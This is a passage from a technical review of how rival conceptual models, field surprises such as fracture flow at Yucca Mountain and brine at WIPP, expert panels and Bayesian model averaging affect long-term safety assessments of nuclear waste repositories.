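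Sandia ran both models again in its next assessment, which Wilson, Gauthier and colleagues (1994) described in *Total-System Performance Assessment for Yucca Mountain*. This time the analysts also varied the climate, the containers and the heat. An average of 0.5 millimetres of water a year passed through the repository in the dry climate, and 10 millimetres in the wet one. The containers were either thin-walled and set upright in boreholes, or larger, more robust and laid flat in the tunnels. The waste gave off either 57 or 114 kilowatts of heat per acre.

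Estimated performance was sensitive to assumptions about how water flows above the water table and how it reaches the waste. Doubling the heat generally made little difference, because a hotter repository kept some areas dry but sent more water to others. In the weeps model, larger containers gave larger releases.

### A worked example of the two models

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the two models can disagree so much, and why the size of a container matters in one of them. Suppose a repository holds 10,000 containers, each with a footprint of one square metre. If every weep carries the same amount of water and the weeps are scattered at random, the expected number of containers under a weep is

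n = q × N × a ÷ Q

Here q is the flow through the mountain in metres a year, N is the number of containers, a is the footprint of each, and Q is the volume of water that one weep carries in a year. Let Q be 50 cubic metres. In the wet climate,

n = 0.01 × 10,000 × 1 ÷ 50 = 2

so only two of the 10,000 containers get wet. In the dry climate there are fewer weeps, and n falls to 0.1, or about a one-in-ten chance that a single container gets wet. In the soaking model, a simplified version of the composite-porosity model in which all the water moves through the pores, every container gets wet in either climate.

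Suppose also that each wet container starts to leak when the repository closes, and loses its contents evenly over 10,000 years however much water reaches it. The travel time through the rock is 30 years in a weep. In the soaking model it is 3,000 years in the wet climate and 60,000 in the dry one. Ignoring radioactive decay, the results are:

| | Soaking, wet climate | Soaking, dry climate | Weeps, wet climate | Weeps, dry climate |
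|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wet containers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Travel time to the water table (years) | 3,000 | 60,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Release by year 1,000 (in containers of waste) | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Release by year 10,000 (in containers of waste) | 7,000 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

Which model is more pessimistic depends on the climate and the time period. Over the first 1,000 years, only the weeps model predicts any release. Over 10,000 years in the wet climate, the soaking model predicts a release 3,500 times larger than the weeps model. In the dry climate, the weeps model predicts the larger release because the soaking water has not yet reached the water table. An assessor who wanted to carry forward only the pessimistic model, as the Yucca Mountain project later did with stress corrosion cracking, would first have to choose a climate and a time limit.

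If there were half as many containers, each twice as large in footprint and contents, the expected number under a weep would still be two, but each would hold twice as much waste, so the release would double. In the soaking model the total would not change, because all the waste gets wet either way. An engineer who trusted the soaking model would therefore see no reason to avoid large containers. Wilson and colleagues recommended that the project evaluate how large containers would affect the site's performance.

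### Gas and groundwater at WIPP

Helton and colleagues made a more systematic comparison for WIPP in 1992, using a preliminary assessment from the year before. They started from the model they thought most appropriate. Its main assumptions were that rusting metal and microbes would produce gas in the repository, and that the Culebra, the dolomite layer above the salt, has dual porosity. In a dual-porosity layer, water flows through fractures while dissolved atoms also diffuse into the still water in the pores between the fractures.

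They then changed the assumptions to make five variants:

| Variant | Gas in the repository | Transport through the Culebra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Fractures and pores |
| 2 | Yes | Fractures only |
| 3 | No | Fractures only |
| 4 | Yes | Fractures and pores, but no atoms stick to the rock |
| 5 | Yes | Fractures and pores, with extremes of climate |

Variants 1 and 2 each change one assumption, and variant 3 changes both. With the original, they form a two-by-two experiment that can show whether the two changes do more harm together than separately. They might, because a bad assumption about gas may do no harm if the Culebra still holds back all the radionuclides.

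Gas affects the result because its pressure can keep brine out of the repository. With less brine, less waste dissolves and a smaller volume of contaminated water can rise up a borehole.

The assumption about pores affects how long the dissolved atoms take to cross the Culebra. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fractures hold water in a thousandth of the rock's volume and the pores hold it in 15 percent. If an atom has time to spread evenly through both, it spends only one part in 151 of its time in the moving water:

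0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.15) = 1/151

A journey that takes 100 years through the fractures alone then takes about 15,100 years, longer than the EPA's 10,000-year period. If the atoms also stick to the surfaces of the pores, it takes even longer. Changing this assumption can therefore change the calculated release from zero to a substantial amount.

In the original model, the exceedance curves lay well below the EPA's limits, even after Helton and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. Almost all the release came from drill cuttings. All five variants concerned groundwater, so they left the release from cuttings unchanged and could only increase the relative importance of groundwater.

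When one release pathway dominates the total, it can hide a large effect from changing the conceptual model of another. Suppose cuttings release 0.05 of the allowed amount and groundwater releases 0.00001. If a new transport model multiplies the groundwater release by 1,000, to 0.01, the total rises only from about 0.05 to 0.06. If the new model multiplied it by 200,000 instead, the groundwater release alone would be twice the allowed amount. The assessor has to run the new model to find out whether the increase is small enough for the cuttings to hide.

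The 1991 assessment, unlike the 1996 one, treated the rate of drilling into the repository as uncertain, and this rate contributed most to the spread of the WIPP curves. Judged by the total release alone, parameters mattered more than model structure in 1991, mainly because drilling sends waste up the borehole without involving either of the disputed models.

Sandia's 1992 assessment of WIPP compared three models of transport through the Culebra and two ways to estimate the probability of drilling. The analysts thought the most realistic combination was dual porosity, sorption onto the rock, and drilling rates based on an expert panel's judgement. With that combination, the mean exceedance curve for drilling 1,000 years after closure was more than a factor of ten below the limits.

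An earlier demonstration for WIPP produced one curve above the EPA's limits, but it relied on both conservative data and conservative models, so it is hard to tell from that curve how much of the excess came from the models.

### Scenarios and parameters in GESAMAC

The European research project GESAMAC compared scenarios instead of conceptual models. In *Scenario and parametric uncertainty in GESAMAC*, Draper, Pereira and colleagues (1999) set out a general framework that treats the model structure, the scenario, the parameters and the final prediction as sources of uncertainty. Their calculations covered the scenario and the parameters.

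The researchers used GTMCHEM, a computer program that follows radioactive atoms along a one-dimensional path through the rock and up to the surface. It calculated the highest dose people would receive from iodine-129, an isotope that lasts for millions of years and moves easily with groundwater. The scenarios included a reference case, a fast path through the rock, an advancing glacier and mistakes in disposing of the waste. Each scenario had a probability, and the researchers sampled the uncertain parameters within each one.

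Draper and colleagues divided the variance of the dose with the same formula used for models A and B in the earlier example, with scenarios in place of models. Both the mean dose and the range around it were larger when they included uncertainty about the scenario than when they ignored it.

The mean rose because the reference case alone leaves out unlikely futures in which the dose is much higher. Accounting for more uncertainty made the site look worse, as it does when an assessor adds model B to model A.

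GESAMAC gives only indirect evidence about model structure, because the same program calculated the dose in every scenario. But the difference between a scenario and a conceptual model can be small. For example, a fast path through the rock belongs to a scenario if a future earthquake might open it, but if the path may already exist, whether to include it is a question about the conceptual model. The dose calculation could be the same in both cases, although the path's probability would rest on different evidence.

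*The EVEREST project* (1997), a larger European study, tested how sensitive the predicted consequences were to the parameters, conceptual models and scenarios for repositories in clay, granite and salt. The researchers used both random sampling and single calculations with fixed inputs. Single calculations make it easy to compare two models directly, but on their own they can't show whether the difference in results is large compared with the spread caused by parameter uncertainty.

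### Why the answer depends on the output

The studies disagree on whether model structure matters more than parameters, largely because they measured different things. Gallegos found that conceptual assumptions had a large effect on the release to the water table, which depends directly on how water and radioactive atoms move through the rock above it. At WIPP, Helton and colleagues measured the total release across the site's boundary and at the surface, most of which did not depend on the models they had changed.

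Even for a single site, the answer can change with the output. Suppose that in the worked example the two flow models are equally likely, and so are the two climates. The variance of any output then has one part from the choice of flow model, one from the climate, and one from the interaction between them. The interaction arises because the climate matters more in one model than in the other.

| Output | Share from the flow model | Share from the climate | Share from the interaction |
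|---|---|---|---|
| Release by year 10,000 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Travel time in years | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Logarithm of the travel time | 89% | 5% | 5% |

The last two rows describe the same travel times on different scales. In years, the gap between 3,000 and 60,000 is very large, so the climate accounts for a good deal of the variance. On a logarithmic scale, which counts factors of ten, the gap between 30 and 3,000 is larger than the gap between 3,000 and 60,000, and the flow model accounts for nearly all of the variance. Both scales are valid, but neither is much use to a regulator who wants to know whether waste will arrive within 10,000 years. Counting how many of the four cases pass would be more useful.

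The interaction also makes the result depend on how the analyst groups the cases. The formula GESAMAC used has only two terms and counts any interaction as variance within a scenario. Applied to the first row of the table, with flow models in place of scenarios, it would assign a third of the variance to the flow model and two thirds to the climate. Grouping the same four numbers by climate first would reverse these shares. Draper and colleagues also used a more general sensitivity analysis method, an extension of the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test. It varies every input at a different frequency and finds how strongly each frequency appears in the output. It can measure an input's effect alone and in combination with the others.

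The length of the regulatory period matters too. The 1991 assessment of Yucca Mountain added up releases over 10,000 years because the EPA's rule at the time required it. In 1992 Congress ordered a change to a limit on individual dose, and later assessments ran to a million years. Wilson and colleagues expected a dose limit to change which research was worth doing. They wanted more work on how water reaches the containers and on groundwater paths below the water table. They also suggested studying containers that fail slowly, since a dose depends on how fast the waste escapes as well as on the total amount.

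According to the EPA, container failure dominates the size and timing of the highest dose over a million years. Swapping corrosion models might therefore matter more than swapping water flow models. But the EPA based its finding on performance assessments of the site, and such a ranking holds only for the models used in those assessments. In the weeps version of the worked example, 9,998 of the 10,000 containers stay dry, so the failure times of most containers hardly affect the groundwater release.

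The choice of conceptual model tends to matter more than parameter values when the rival models disagree about something that directly affects the output and measurements do not constrain them to agree. Parameters tend to matter more when most of the release takes a route that the disputed models do not describe. An assessor can sometimes guess which case applies, but in the WIPP study that would have required knowing that cuttings dominated the total release, which is itself a model result.

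### Models that nobody wrote down

Gallegos chose the six models of the same column of rock, so they are not a random sample of all possible models. Another analyst might have chosen six that were more alike or less so. The spread between their curves shows that the assumptions matter, but it cannot be used as a probability distribution without a weight for each model. Larger sets have the same problem, including the 25 models used in a later study in Nevada.

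The two flow models of Yucca Mountain look more like a complete set, because one links the cracks closely to the pores and the other does not link them at all. It is natural to assume that the truth lies somewhere between. But the worked example shows that an intermediate case can be worse than both extremes. Suppose that in the dry climate a fifth of the water runs down fast cracks that soak the rock around them only near the repository, and so wet a tenth of the containers. The waste from 1,000 containers then reaches the water table after about 30 years, and the release by year 10,000 is close to

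1,000 × (10,000 − 30) ÷ 10,000 = 997 containers of waste

compared with 0 in the soaking model and 0.1 in the weeps model. The new model combines the wide spread of water in one with the speed of the other, and running both of the original models any number of times would not have produced it.

Rival models also share assumptions that nobody thought to vary. Both 1991 models used the same description of the groundwater beneath the mountain, so an error in that description would have affected both curves. Neither model was designed to test the later proposal that heat from the waste would draw water inward at a failed container.

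The EPA distinguishes an assessment's precision (how closely several calculations agree) from its accuracy (how well they match what the site will do). It states that nobody can verify accuracy over such long periods, and that it remains a matter of professional judgement. Swapping models measures only precision. When the results for an output are far apart, at least one model must be badly wrong about it, but the calculation does not show which.

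Underground measurements can sometimes settle the choice between conceptual models. For the two models of Yucca Mountain, it would help most to know how much water passes through the rock and whether any of it flows through the fractures. Wilson and colleagues put both among their main recommendations for further study of the site, and researchers later found evidence of fast flow there.

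## Field data that overturned a conceptual model

Field measurements can help assessors choose between existing models, but they can also show that the accepted model is wrong. In *The conceptualization model problem*, Bredehoeft (2005) defined a surprise as new data that invalidate the prevailing conceptual model, and he described it as a paradigm shift. Evidence that water runs down cracks instead of soaking through the rock would be a surprise in this sense, but a new parameter value would not.

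### How often it happens

Bredehoeft argued in 2003 that modellers can often calibrate a wrong model. In 2005 he estimated that new data expose a wrong model in 20 to 30 percent of model analyses.

He described the evidence for this rate as "limited empirical data". Many of the works he cites are post-audits, in which hydrologists compare an old model's predictions with what happened. They include studies of a river basin in Nebraska, the Coachella Valley in California and a reactor testing station in Idaho.

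It can be hard to decide whether a failed prediction counts as a surprise. In one post-audit that Bredehoeft cites, measurements in 77 wells showed that the model had overpredicted the fall in water levels between 1965 and 1974 by an average of 73 feet (22 metres). The modellers had assumed far too much pumping, an input error that could account for the average error. But the errors at individual wells did not follow the errors in pumping, so the model's structure may also have been wrong, perhaps because it treated a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional.

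The cases are not a random sample of groundwater models. Hydrologists can only do a post-audit where someone has kept measuring, and they may be more likely to publish one when the model failed, which would make the rate too high. But a wrong model that nobody checks never produces a surprise, which would make the rate too low. Even a random sample would leave the rate uncertain. Five surprises in 20 cases would give a rate of 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 9 to 49 percent. With 25 in 100, the interval would still be 17 to 35 percent.

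Bredehoeft saw no ready cure but suggested two partial remedies. One is to collect as much data as is feasible with every applicable method, because a different kind of measurement may reveal what the usual kind cannot. The other is for analysts to stay open to dramatic changes in the model. He did not think surprises make models unusable, and he accepted that the choice of a conceptual model is ultimately subjective. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* similarly recommends continuing to monitor an aquifer and periodically re-evaluating its model.

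In *The future of hydrogeology*, Voss, the journal's editor, called the article "challenging" and doubted that new data solve the problem. Voss asked what a modeller can do after a surprise except rework the model until it fits the new data. Those data can then no longer test the model, because they were used to build it. Voss also observed that hydrologists rarely use new data to check a model.

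When Konikow and Bredehoeft argued in 1992 that nobody can validate a groundwater model, other hydrologists raised the broader objection that such models rest on the conservation of mass and Darcy's law, which nobody expects to see overturned. This is a fair answer to doubts about the physics. But surprises usually concern where the water goes, and both laws hold whether it flows through pores or cracks.

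### Applying the rate to a repository

An ordinary groundwater study might have a modest budget and predict water levels for a few decades. The teams at WIPP and Yucca Mountain collected data for many years and faced outside reviewers, so each of their models may have been less likely to fail than a typical one. But their predictions cover far longer periods, and Bredehoeft thought long-term prediction makes the uncertainty worse.

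If a repository assessment has ten linked models, each with an independent 25 percent chance of a surprise, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

A surprise may reduce the dose, however, so this is not the chance that the site fails.

Some assessors might use Bredehoeft's rate as the weight for models nobody has thought of. In the earlier example with models A and B, the mean dose was 5.9 millirem a year. If the assessor reserves a quarter of the weight for unknown models, the site stays below the 15 millirem limit only if those models would give less than about 42 millirem on average, compared with 188 when 5 percent was reserved. This threshold depends heavily on the rate, but Bredehoeft's evidence is too weak to establish the rate for a repository and gives no information about the size of the resulting dose.

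### More water through Yucca Mountain

In *Development of the Conceptual Model of Unsaturated Zone Hydrology at Yucca Mountain*, Flint, Flint and colleagues recount the best-documented surprise at a repository site. In 1983, US Geological Survey scientists estimated that about 6 millimetres of water a year entered the mountain and ran down through fractures in the rock that would hold the waste.

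A year later two of the Survey's hydrologists, Montazer and Wilson, proposed a different model. They thought a layer of softer tuff above the repository diverted most of the water sideways into faults. Only about 0.5 millimetres a year would continue downwards, soaking slowly through the pores of the repository rock. This model guided research for the next ten years.

Modellers believed that fractures carry water only when the rock beside them is saturated. Because measurements showed that the rock was only partly saturated, they concluded that the flow must be small enough for the pores to carry. *Unsaturated flow modeling in performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Birkholzer and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the simulations of the time, the flow could not exceed 0.5 millimetres a year and still match the measured saturation. This limit therefore came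 partly from the model's structure.

In the 1990s the Survey's scientists measured how water moved through shallow boreholes after rain and used the results to map infiltration across the mountain. Their 1996 map showed an average of about 4.5 millimetres a year over the repository area, with as much as 80 millimetres in some places. When modellers used earlier maps from the same work, the simulated rock became saturated, contrary to the measurements. Some modellers then scaled the infiltration down until the old model worked again.

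Borehole temperatures and studies of perched water made this hard to defend, because both implied a flow of 5 to 10 millimetres a year. If the pores can carry only 0.5 millimetres a year and little water escapes sideways, the fractures must carry 4.5 millimetres of a 5-millimetre flow, or 90 percent. By 1995 most of the project's hydrologists had accepted fracture flow in the repository rock. Modellers then let water run down fractures beside unsaturated rock, in one case by reducing the simulated contact area between the two by a factor of 100.

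| Date | Flow at the repository (millimetres a year) | Main path through the repository rock |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | About 6 | Fractures |
| 1984 | About 0.5 | Pores |
| 1991 assessment | Mean of 1 | Pores in one model, fractures in the other |
| 2000 | About 5 to 10 | Fractures |

Flint and colleagues remark that the 1983 model was perhaps closer to the 2000 model than any in between. Scientists had therefore already published the better model and set it aside before this surprise.

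### Whether the earlier ranges contained the new flow

The 1984 assessment used rates of 0.1 and 0.5 millimetres a year for the present climate, and 5 and 20 for a wetter future. The assessors took the 5 from the 1983 fracture model and applied it to the future climate, but it was the correct rate for the present one.

In 1991 the assessors sampled the flow from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 millimetre, which was meant to cover wetter climates as well. For such a distribution, the chance of a flow above 5 millimetres is

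P(q > 5) = exp(−5) ≈ 0.007

so about seven runs in 1,000 would have used a value in the range that scientists later accepted. Flint and colleagues describe the 1991 distribution as narrower still, with less than a 1 percent chance of more than 3 millimetres, whereas the exponential formula gives 5 percent. On either account, the range contained the new value but gave it almost no weight.

A wider range would have helped only partly, because the composite-porosity model would have predicted saturated rock at high flows, a problem the weeps model did not have.

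Scientists still disputed the size of the flow after they agreed on its path. *Are Arid Regions Always that Appropriate for Waste Disposal?* (2020) recounts that the Department of Energy abandoned the Survey's infiltration model after questions about quality assurance in 2005. Sandia built a replacement that used soil properties from Hanford, a nuclear site in Washington State. The new model generally gave higher infiltration, and analysts adjusted the results statistically to bring them closer to earlier estimates. The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board said that the adjustment "does not have a strong technical basis". The department still used the results in its licence application.

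### Chlorine from bomb tests

Nuclear tests in the Pacific in the 1950s and early 1960s put large amounts of radioactive chlorine-36 into the atmosphere, and rain carried it to the ground around the world. If water deep in the mountain contains this chlorine, some of that water must have come from the surface since the tests.

Scientists at Los Alamos measured chlorine-36 in salts from the walls of a tunnel that the project dug between 1994 and 1997. Rain over the past 10,000 years has had a natural ratio of about 500 chlorine-36 atoms per 10¹⁵ chlorine atoms, and older rain sometimes reached about 1,100. In *Chlorine-36 investigations of groundwater infiltration in the Exploratory Studies Facility*, the team took ratios above 1,250 to mean that water had travelled from the surface to the tunnel's depth in less than 40 years.

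The first results became public in April 1996, when the Las Vegas Sun's *Tainted rocks found* reported high ratios at five places along the tunnel. *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Paces and Roback, 2006) gives the final count as 37 of 288 samples above the threshold, at depths of 200 to 300 metres. The Los Alamos team attributed the pattern to faults that cut the softer tuff and let a little water bypass it. Their simulations also required thin soil and an infiltration rate of at least 1 or 2 millimetres a year.

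Contamination was a real possibility. In an earlier borehole, the team had found ratios as high as 27,040 in rock cuttings. They later learned that the drilling equipment had been used near the site of old nuclear rocket tests, where soil ratios reached 227,102. Solid core from the same borehole gave lower ratios, but most were still above the threshold.

The department asked the Geological Survey to check the tunnel results. The Survey drilled 50 new boreholes across two fault zones, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysed the samples. The first attempt failed because the method pulverized the rock and released old chlorine, which diluted any signal from the bombs. With a gentler method, 34 samples from around one of the faults gave ratios between 137 and 615, none near the threshold.

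Both groups then analysed core from a small side tunnel at that fault. Livermore's six samples ranged from 226 to 717, and Los Alamos's seven from 1,016 to 8,558. But when the Survey prepared samples and sent them to both laboratories, the results agreed. This suggests that the difference came from how each group chose, handled or prepared its rock, rather than from the final measurement.

A third group, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, also had contamination problems and had to move to another building. Cizdziel (2006), in *Bomb-Pulse Chlorine-36 at the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository Horizon*, reports one reliable tunnel sample above the threshold, at 1,590. A separate sample from the same fault gave 1,160, and the group ran out of time to repeat the test. It also could not explain the conflict between the other two groups, partly because rodents had infested a trailer of archived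 samples and someone had sprayed it with chlorine bleach. Funding ended in 2006 before the question was resolved.

The failure to reproduce the result weakens the claim that some water reaches the repository within 50 years. It does not restore support for the 1984 model, because the infiltration maps, borehole temperatures and perched water are also evidence of fracture flow. Tritium, another product of the bomb tests, provides some independent support for fast paths. Paces and Roback report it in pore water from several places underground, though the Survey and Los Alamos disagreed about how much tritium is needed to show that the water is recent.

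### The verdict on Yucca Mountain

The change of model cut the estimated time for water to travel through the mountain from about 100,000 years to less than 10,000, according to Flint and colleagues. Slow water alone could have kept most dissolved waste away from people for the first 10,000 years under the old model, but after the change the assessors had to rely more on the containers and on the rock's ability to hold back radioactive atoms.

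The official conclusion didn't change. Congress approved the site in 2002, and the NRC's staff later found that the application met the dose limits. Most later models of the mountain included fast paths. In 2003 department officials said the repository's design would compensate for rapid flow through faults and fractures, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *UNLV scientists asked to study Yucca radioactivity*. The field data therefore changed the reasons for thinking the site safe, and made the argument depend more on predictions of how metal corrodes.

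### Brine in the salt at WIPP

Salt was appealing partly because it creeps, so the rooms at WIPP should slowly close and seal the waste in. It also seemed dry. But after miners dug the first tunnels, small amounts of brine seeped out of the walls and into boreholes. This brine comes from the surrounding salt and is separate from the pressurized brine that may lie beneath the repository.

According to the National Research Council's *Brine Inflow to Excavations in the Salado* (1996), the seeps led scientists to assume that the salt has a very low but finite permeability, between about 10⁻²¹ and 10⁻²³ square metres. A calculation with an invented pressure drop shows how little brine this lets through. If the pressure falls by 12 million pascals over 10 metres of salt, and the brine has a viscosity of 0.002 pascal-seconds, the highest permeability gives a flow through each square metre of wall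 of

q = 10⁻²¹ × 12,000,000 ÷ (0.002 × 10) = 6 × 10⁻¹³ metres per second

or about 0.02 litres a year. Over 10,000 years that would come to roughly 190 litres if the pressure difference lasted. With the lowest permeability it would be about 2 litres.

Such small amounts matter because the waste and its drums contain a lot of iron. When iron rusts without oxygen, it takes the oxygen from water and releases hydrogen:

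Fe + 2H₂O → Fe(OH)₂ + H₂

This reaction yields about 28,000 moles of hydrogen from each cubic metre of water. Even at the pressure of the overlying rock, about 15 million pascals, that much gas takes up 4 or 5 cubic metres. Microbes that feed on paper and other organic waste produce more gas. The gas resists both the creep of the salt and the inflow of brine, so an assessor cannot properly calculate gas production, salt creep or brine inflow without the other two.

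Modelers took years to incorporate the field findings. *Systems Analysis Long Term Radionuclide Transport and Dose Assessments* (Lappin, 1989) covered brine inflow and gas generation, and compared then-current models with those behind the site's 1980 environmental impact statement. In *Coupled Multiphase Flow and Closure Analysis*, Freeze, Larson and Davies (1995) adapted a flow program to simulate gas generation, creep, and the combined movement of brine and gas in a single disposal room.

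No parameter range in a model of dry salt could have covered this change. An analyst might have sampled a small permeability instead of zero, which would have let in some brine, but the model would still not have included gas. In this respect the finding at WIPP departed further from the original model than the one at Yucca Mountain, where the new flow was at the edge of the old range.

*Parameter Sensitivity Studies of Selected Components* (Rechard, 1990) found that no waste would leave the area of an undisturbed repository in 10,000 years. Models that included gas gave the same result, but they were too rudimentary to be conclusive. The results of the 1996 assessment, which included both brine and gas, also met the EPA's limits, although gas created a new way for waste to escape, through spallings.

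In the model that replaced the dry-salt model, brine moves through the salt by ordinary Darcy flow. The National Research Council noted several inconsistencies in this idea and described an alternative.

We cannot conclude from these two cases that surprises are usually harmless, since both sites are well known partly because their projects continued after the surprises. Discoveries underground ended the project at the Lyons salt mine in Kansas.

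## Expert panels and Bayesian averaging as ways to weight rival models

When field data are consistent with two or more models, an assessor can include them all with a selection parameter, but each model needs a weight. The weights can come from specialists' judgement, from how well each model fits the measurements, or from both. The Yucca Mountain project relied on specialists for volcanic eruptions and earthquakes, which are too rare near the site to measure their frequency with much confidence.

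### Logic trees

A logic tree shows the choices in an analysis as a series of forks. At each fork, an expert gives every branch a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each path from the trunk to a tip is one complete model, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. The analyst calculates a result at every tip, so the resulting distribution covers rival models as well as uncertain parameter values.

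Suppose an expert must decide how far back to count past eruptions, and whether future ones will stay in the zone where the old ones occurred. In this example, with invented numbers, the expert gives a weight of 0.6 to counting back one million years and 0.4 to counting back five million, then 0.7 to future eruptions staying in the zone and 0.3 to their spreading beyond it.

| Period counted | Future eruptions | Weight | Chance per year of hitting the repository |
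|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | Stay in the zone | 0.42 | 0.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 million years | Spread out | 0.18 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 million years | Stay in the zone | 0.28 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 million years | Spread out | 0.12 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The weighted mean is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ a year, just above the threshold of about 10⁻⁸ below which the licensing rule allows a class of events to be excluded. The assessment therefore includes volcanoes, although 70 percent of the weight is on models that put the rate below the threshold.

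### Ten experts on volcanoes

In 1996 ten specialists each built a tree of this kind, with up to 24 components. They assessed the danger from a dike, a sheet of molten rock that pushes up through a crack and could cut through the repository even if it started some distance away. Kevin Coppersmith, a consultant, describes the study as the project's first formal expert elicitation.

*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* sets out the calculation. Analysts divided the region into squares one kilometre across and, for each tip of each tree, computed

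frequency = Σ (volcanic events a year in a square) × (chance that an event there hits the repository)

The experts disagreed most visibly about where future volcanoes would appear. Some of their models assumed a uniform rate over a region, and others gave each geological zone its own rate. In two other kinds of model, the rate decreased gradually with distance from past activity. Much of the nearby volcanic activity has been in Crater Flat, beside the mountain, so a model that confines future events to Crater Flat gives a low hazard.

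The experts' mean frequencies ranged from 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ a year, a factor of about 20. Wendell Duffield, who gave the lowest, relied heavily on the most recent past and placed most events in Crater Flat. George Thompson, who gave the highest, allowed for as many hidden events as observed ones. The project weighted all ten experts equally, which produced a mean of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and a 90 percent interval from 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁸.

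Four of the ten had means below the 10⁻⁸ threshold, but the decision to keep volcanoes in the assessment does not depend much on the averaging method. The geometric mean of the ten figures, which is less sensitive to a few high values, is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, just above the threshold.

Differences between the experts accounted for about a third of the variance. The rest was each expert's own stated uncertainty, and about 40 percent of that came from estimating a rate from a small number of volcanoes. The choice of spatial model contributed about 14 percent, so by this measure uncertainty in the rate mattered more than uncertainty in the structure of the model.

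The measure covers only the structures that the experts varied, however. For all the main results, the analysts represented a volcanic event as a dike of some length. When they treated events as points instead, the mean fell by a factor of 2.6 to 5.7 × 10⁻⁹, low enough to drop volcanoes from the assessment. The four kinds of spatial model, by comparison, gave means within a factor of two of each other. Dikes are more realistic, so the experts were probably right to use them, but the example shows how much can depend on an assumption that nobody weights against alternatives because nobody disputes it.

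The analysts also tested whether a different panel would have reached a different answer. They simulated 1,000 new panels by drawing ten names at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the result for each. The mean was stable, and they concluded that repeating the study would probably not change it significantly. The test assumes that the ten represent all qualified experts, so it cannot show how the result would change if the organizers had left out a school of thought.

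For earthquakes, the project used six teams of three experts to describe the faults and other sources, and seven specialists to predict how strongly the ground would shake. The 2008 dose calculation sampled the volcano experts' uncertainty about frequency but averaged out the uncertainty of the earthquake experts.

New data can make a panel's weights obsolete. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* considers what an airborne magnetic survey completed in 1999 means for the 1996 experts' estimate. According to the paper, the experts had allowed for at least a few volcanic centres buried under sediment near the mountain. The project later convened experts again. In *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), one of them weighted four models of the future rate of volcanic activity: steady, increasing, a low background rate and a new volcanic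 cycle. The expert used different weights for the next 10,000 years and the next million, since a new cycle is more likely to begin in the longer period.

### What the regulator asks of a panel

The NRC's staff published guidance in the year of the first volcano study, in a document known as NUREG-1563. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996), in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, advise the department to consider a formal panel when any of four conditions holds:

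- nobody can reasonably obtain the data or carry out the analysis
- the uncertainties are large and matter to compliance
- more than one conceptual model fits the available data
- somebody must judge whether a bounding assumption is cautious enough

The third condition describes conceptual model uncertainty almost exactly. The guidance does not require the department to convene a panel, and the staff would also accept informal judgement if the reasoning was clear.

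The recommended procedure has nine steps. The organizers define the objectives and choose experts who are willing to make their names, judgements and any conflicts of interest public. They break the problem into smaller questions, give everyone the same background material and train the experts to express beliefs as probabilities. A specialist in statistics and a generalist then question each expert in private. The experts see their answers as distributions and may revise them. Finally, the organizers combine the judgements and document everything.

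The instructions on combining the judgements are the most important for rival models. The department must preserve each expert's opinion, explain its method of averaging and show what effect the outlying views would have. If experts still disagree widely after hearing each other's arguments, each view should be used separately, either in the performance assessment or as an extreme case in a sensitivity analysis.

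The staff worried that the department would use panels to avoid collecting data, and had criticized it for doing so since 1989. Kotra and colleagues insist that elicitation is no substitute for reasonably obtainable measurements. They also warn that the regulator may not accept the conclusions of even a perfectly run panel.

### Whether the experts' weights are reliable

An expert is well calibrated if about nine in ten of the statements to which he or she gives a probability of 0.9 turn out to be true. Weather forecasters can check their calibration every day. At 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, the average wait for a dike through Yucca Mountain is about 67 million years, which is too long to check the volcano panel's calibration. An organizer could test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, but that skill may not carry over to judging models of rare volcanoes.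 The 1996 study was designed from the start to give its experts equal weights.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In the 1980s two organizations used expert panels to estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear power stations in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites, and the Electric Power Research Institute covered 56 of those. Kotra and colleagues recount that the two studies used essentially the same data but reached significantly different results, mostly because they combined the experts' answers differently. Similar evidence and qualified experts were therefore not enough to make the results reproducible. Livermore later questioned some of its experts again to improve its estimates.

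The volcano estimate looks more stable. Youngs (2002) notes that several independent research groups had published estimates, mostly between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ a year, and the panel's mean lies near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. But all the groups studied the same few volcanoes, so a gap in the geological record could skew all their estimates.

### Letting the data set the weights

Bayesian model averaging begins with prior weights, which may come from a panel, and adjusts them according to how well each model explains the measurements. If Δ is the quantity to predict, such as a dose, D the data and M₁ to M_K the rival models, the averaged prediction is

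p(Δ | D) = Σ p(Δ | Mₖ, D) × p(Mₖ | D)

The last factor is the posterior weight, which Bayes' theorem gives as

p(Mₖ | D) = p(D | Mₖ) × p(Mₖ) ÷ Σ p(D | Mⱼ) × p(Mⱼ)

where p(Mₖ) is the prior weight, the sum runs over all the models, and p(D | Mₖ) is the likelihood, the probability of the measurements if model k is right.

The likelihood is an average over every set of parameter values that the model allows, and for a slow groundwater model it may take many thousands of runs to calculate. In 2003 Shlomo Neuman, a hydrologist at the University of Arizona, proposed a shortcut called maximum likelihood Bayesian model averaging. The modeller calibrates each model once, explores only parameter values around the best fit, and approximates the likelihood with a formula:

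p(D | Mₖ) ∝ exp(−ICₖ ÷ 2), with IC = N × ln(S ÷ N) + penalty

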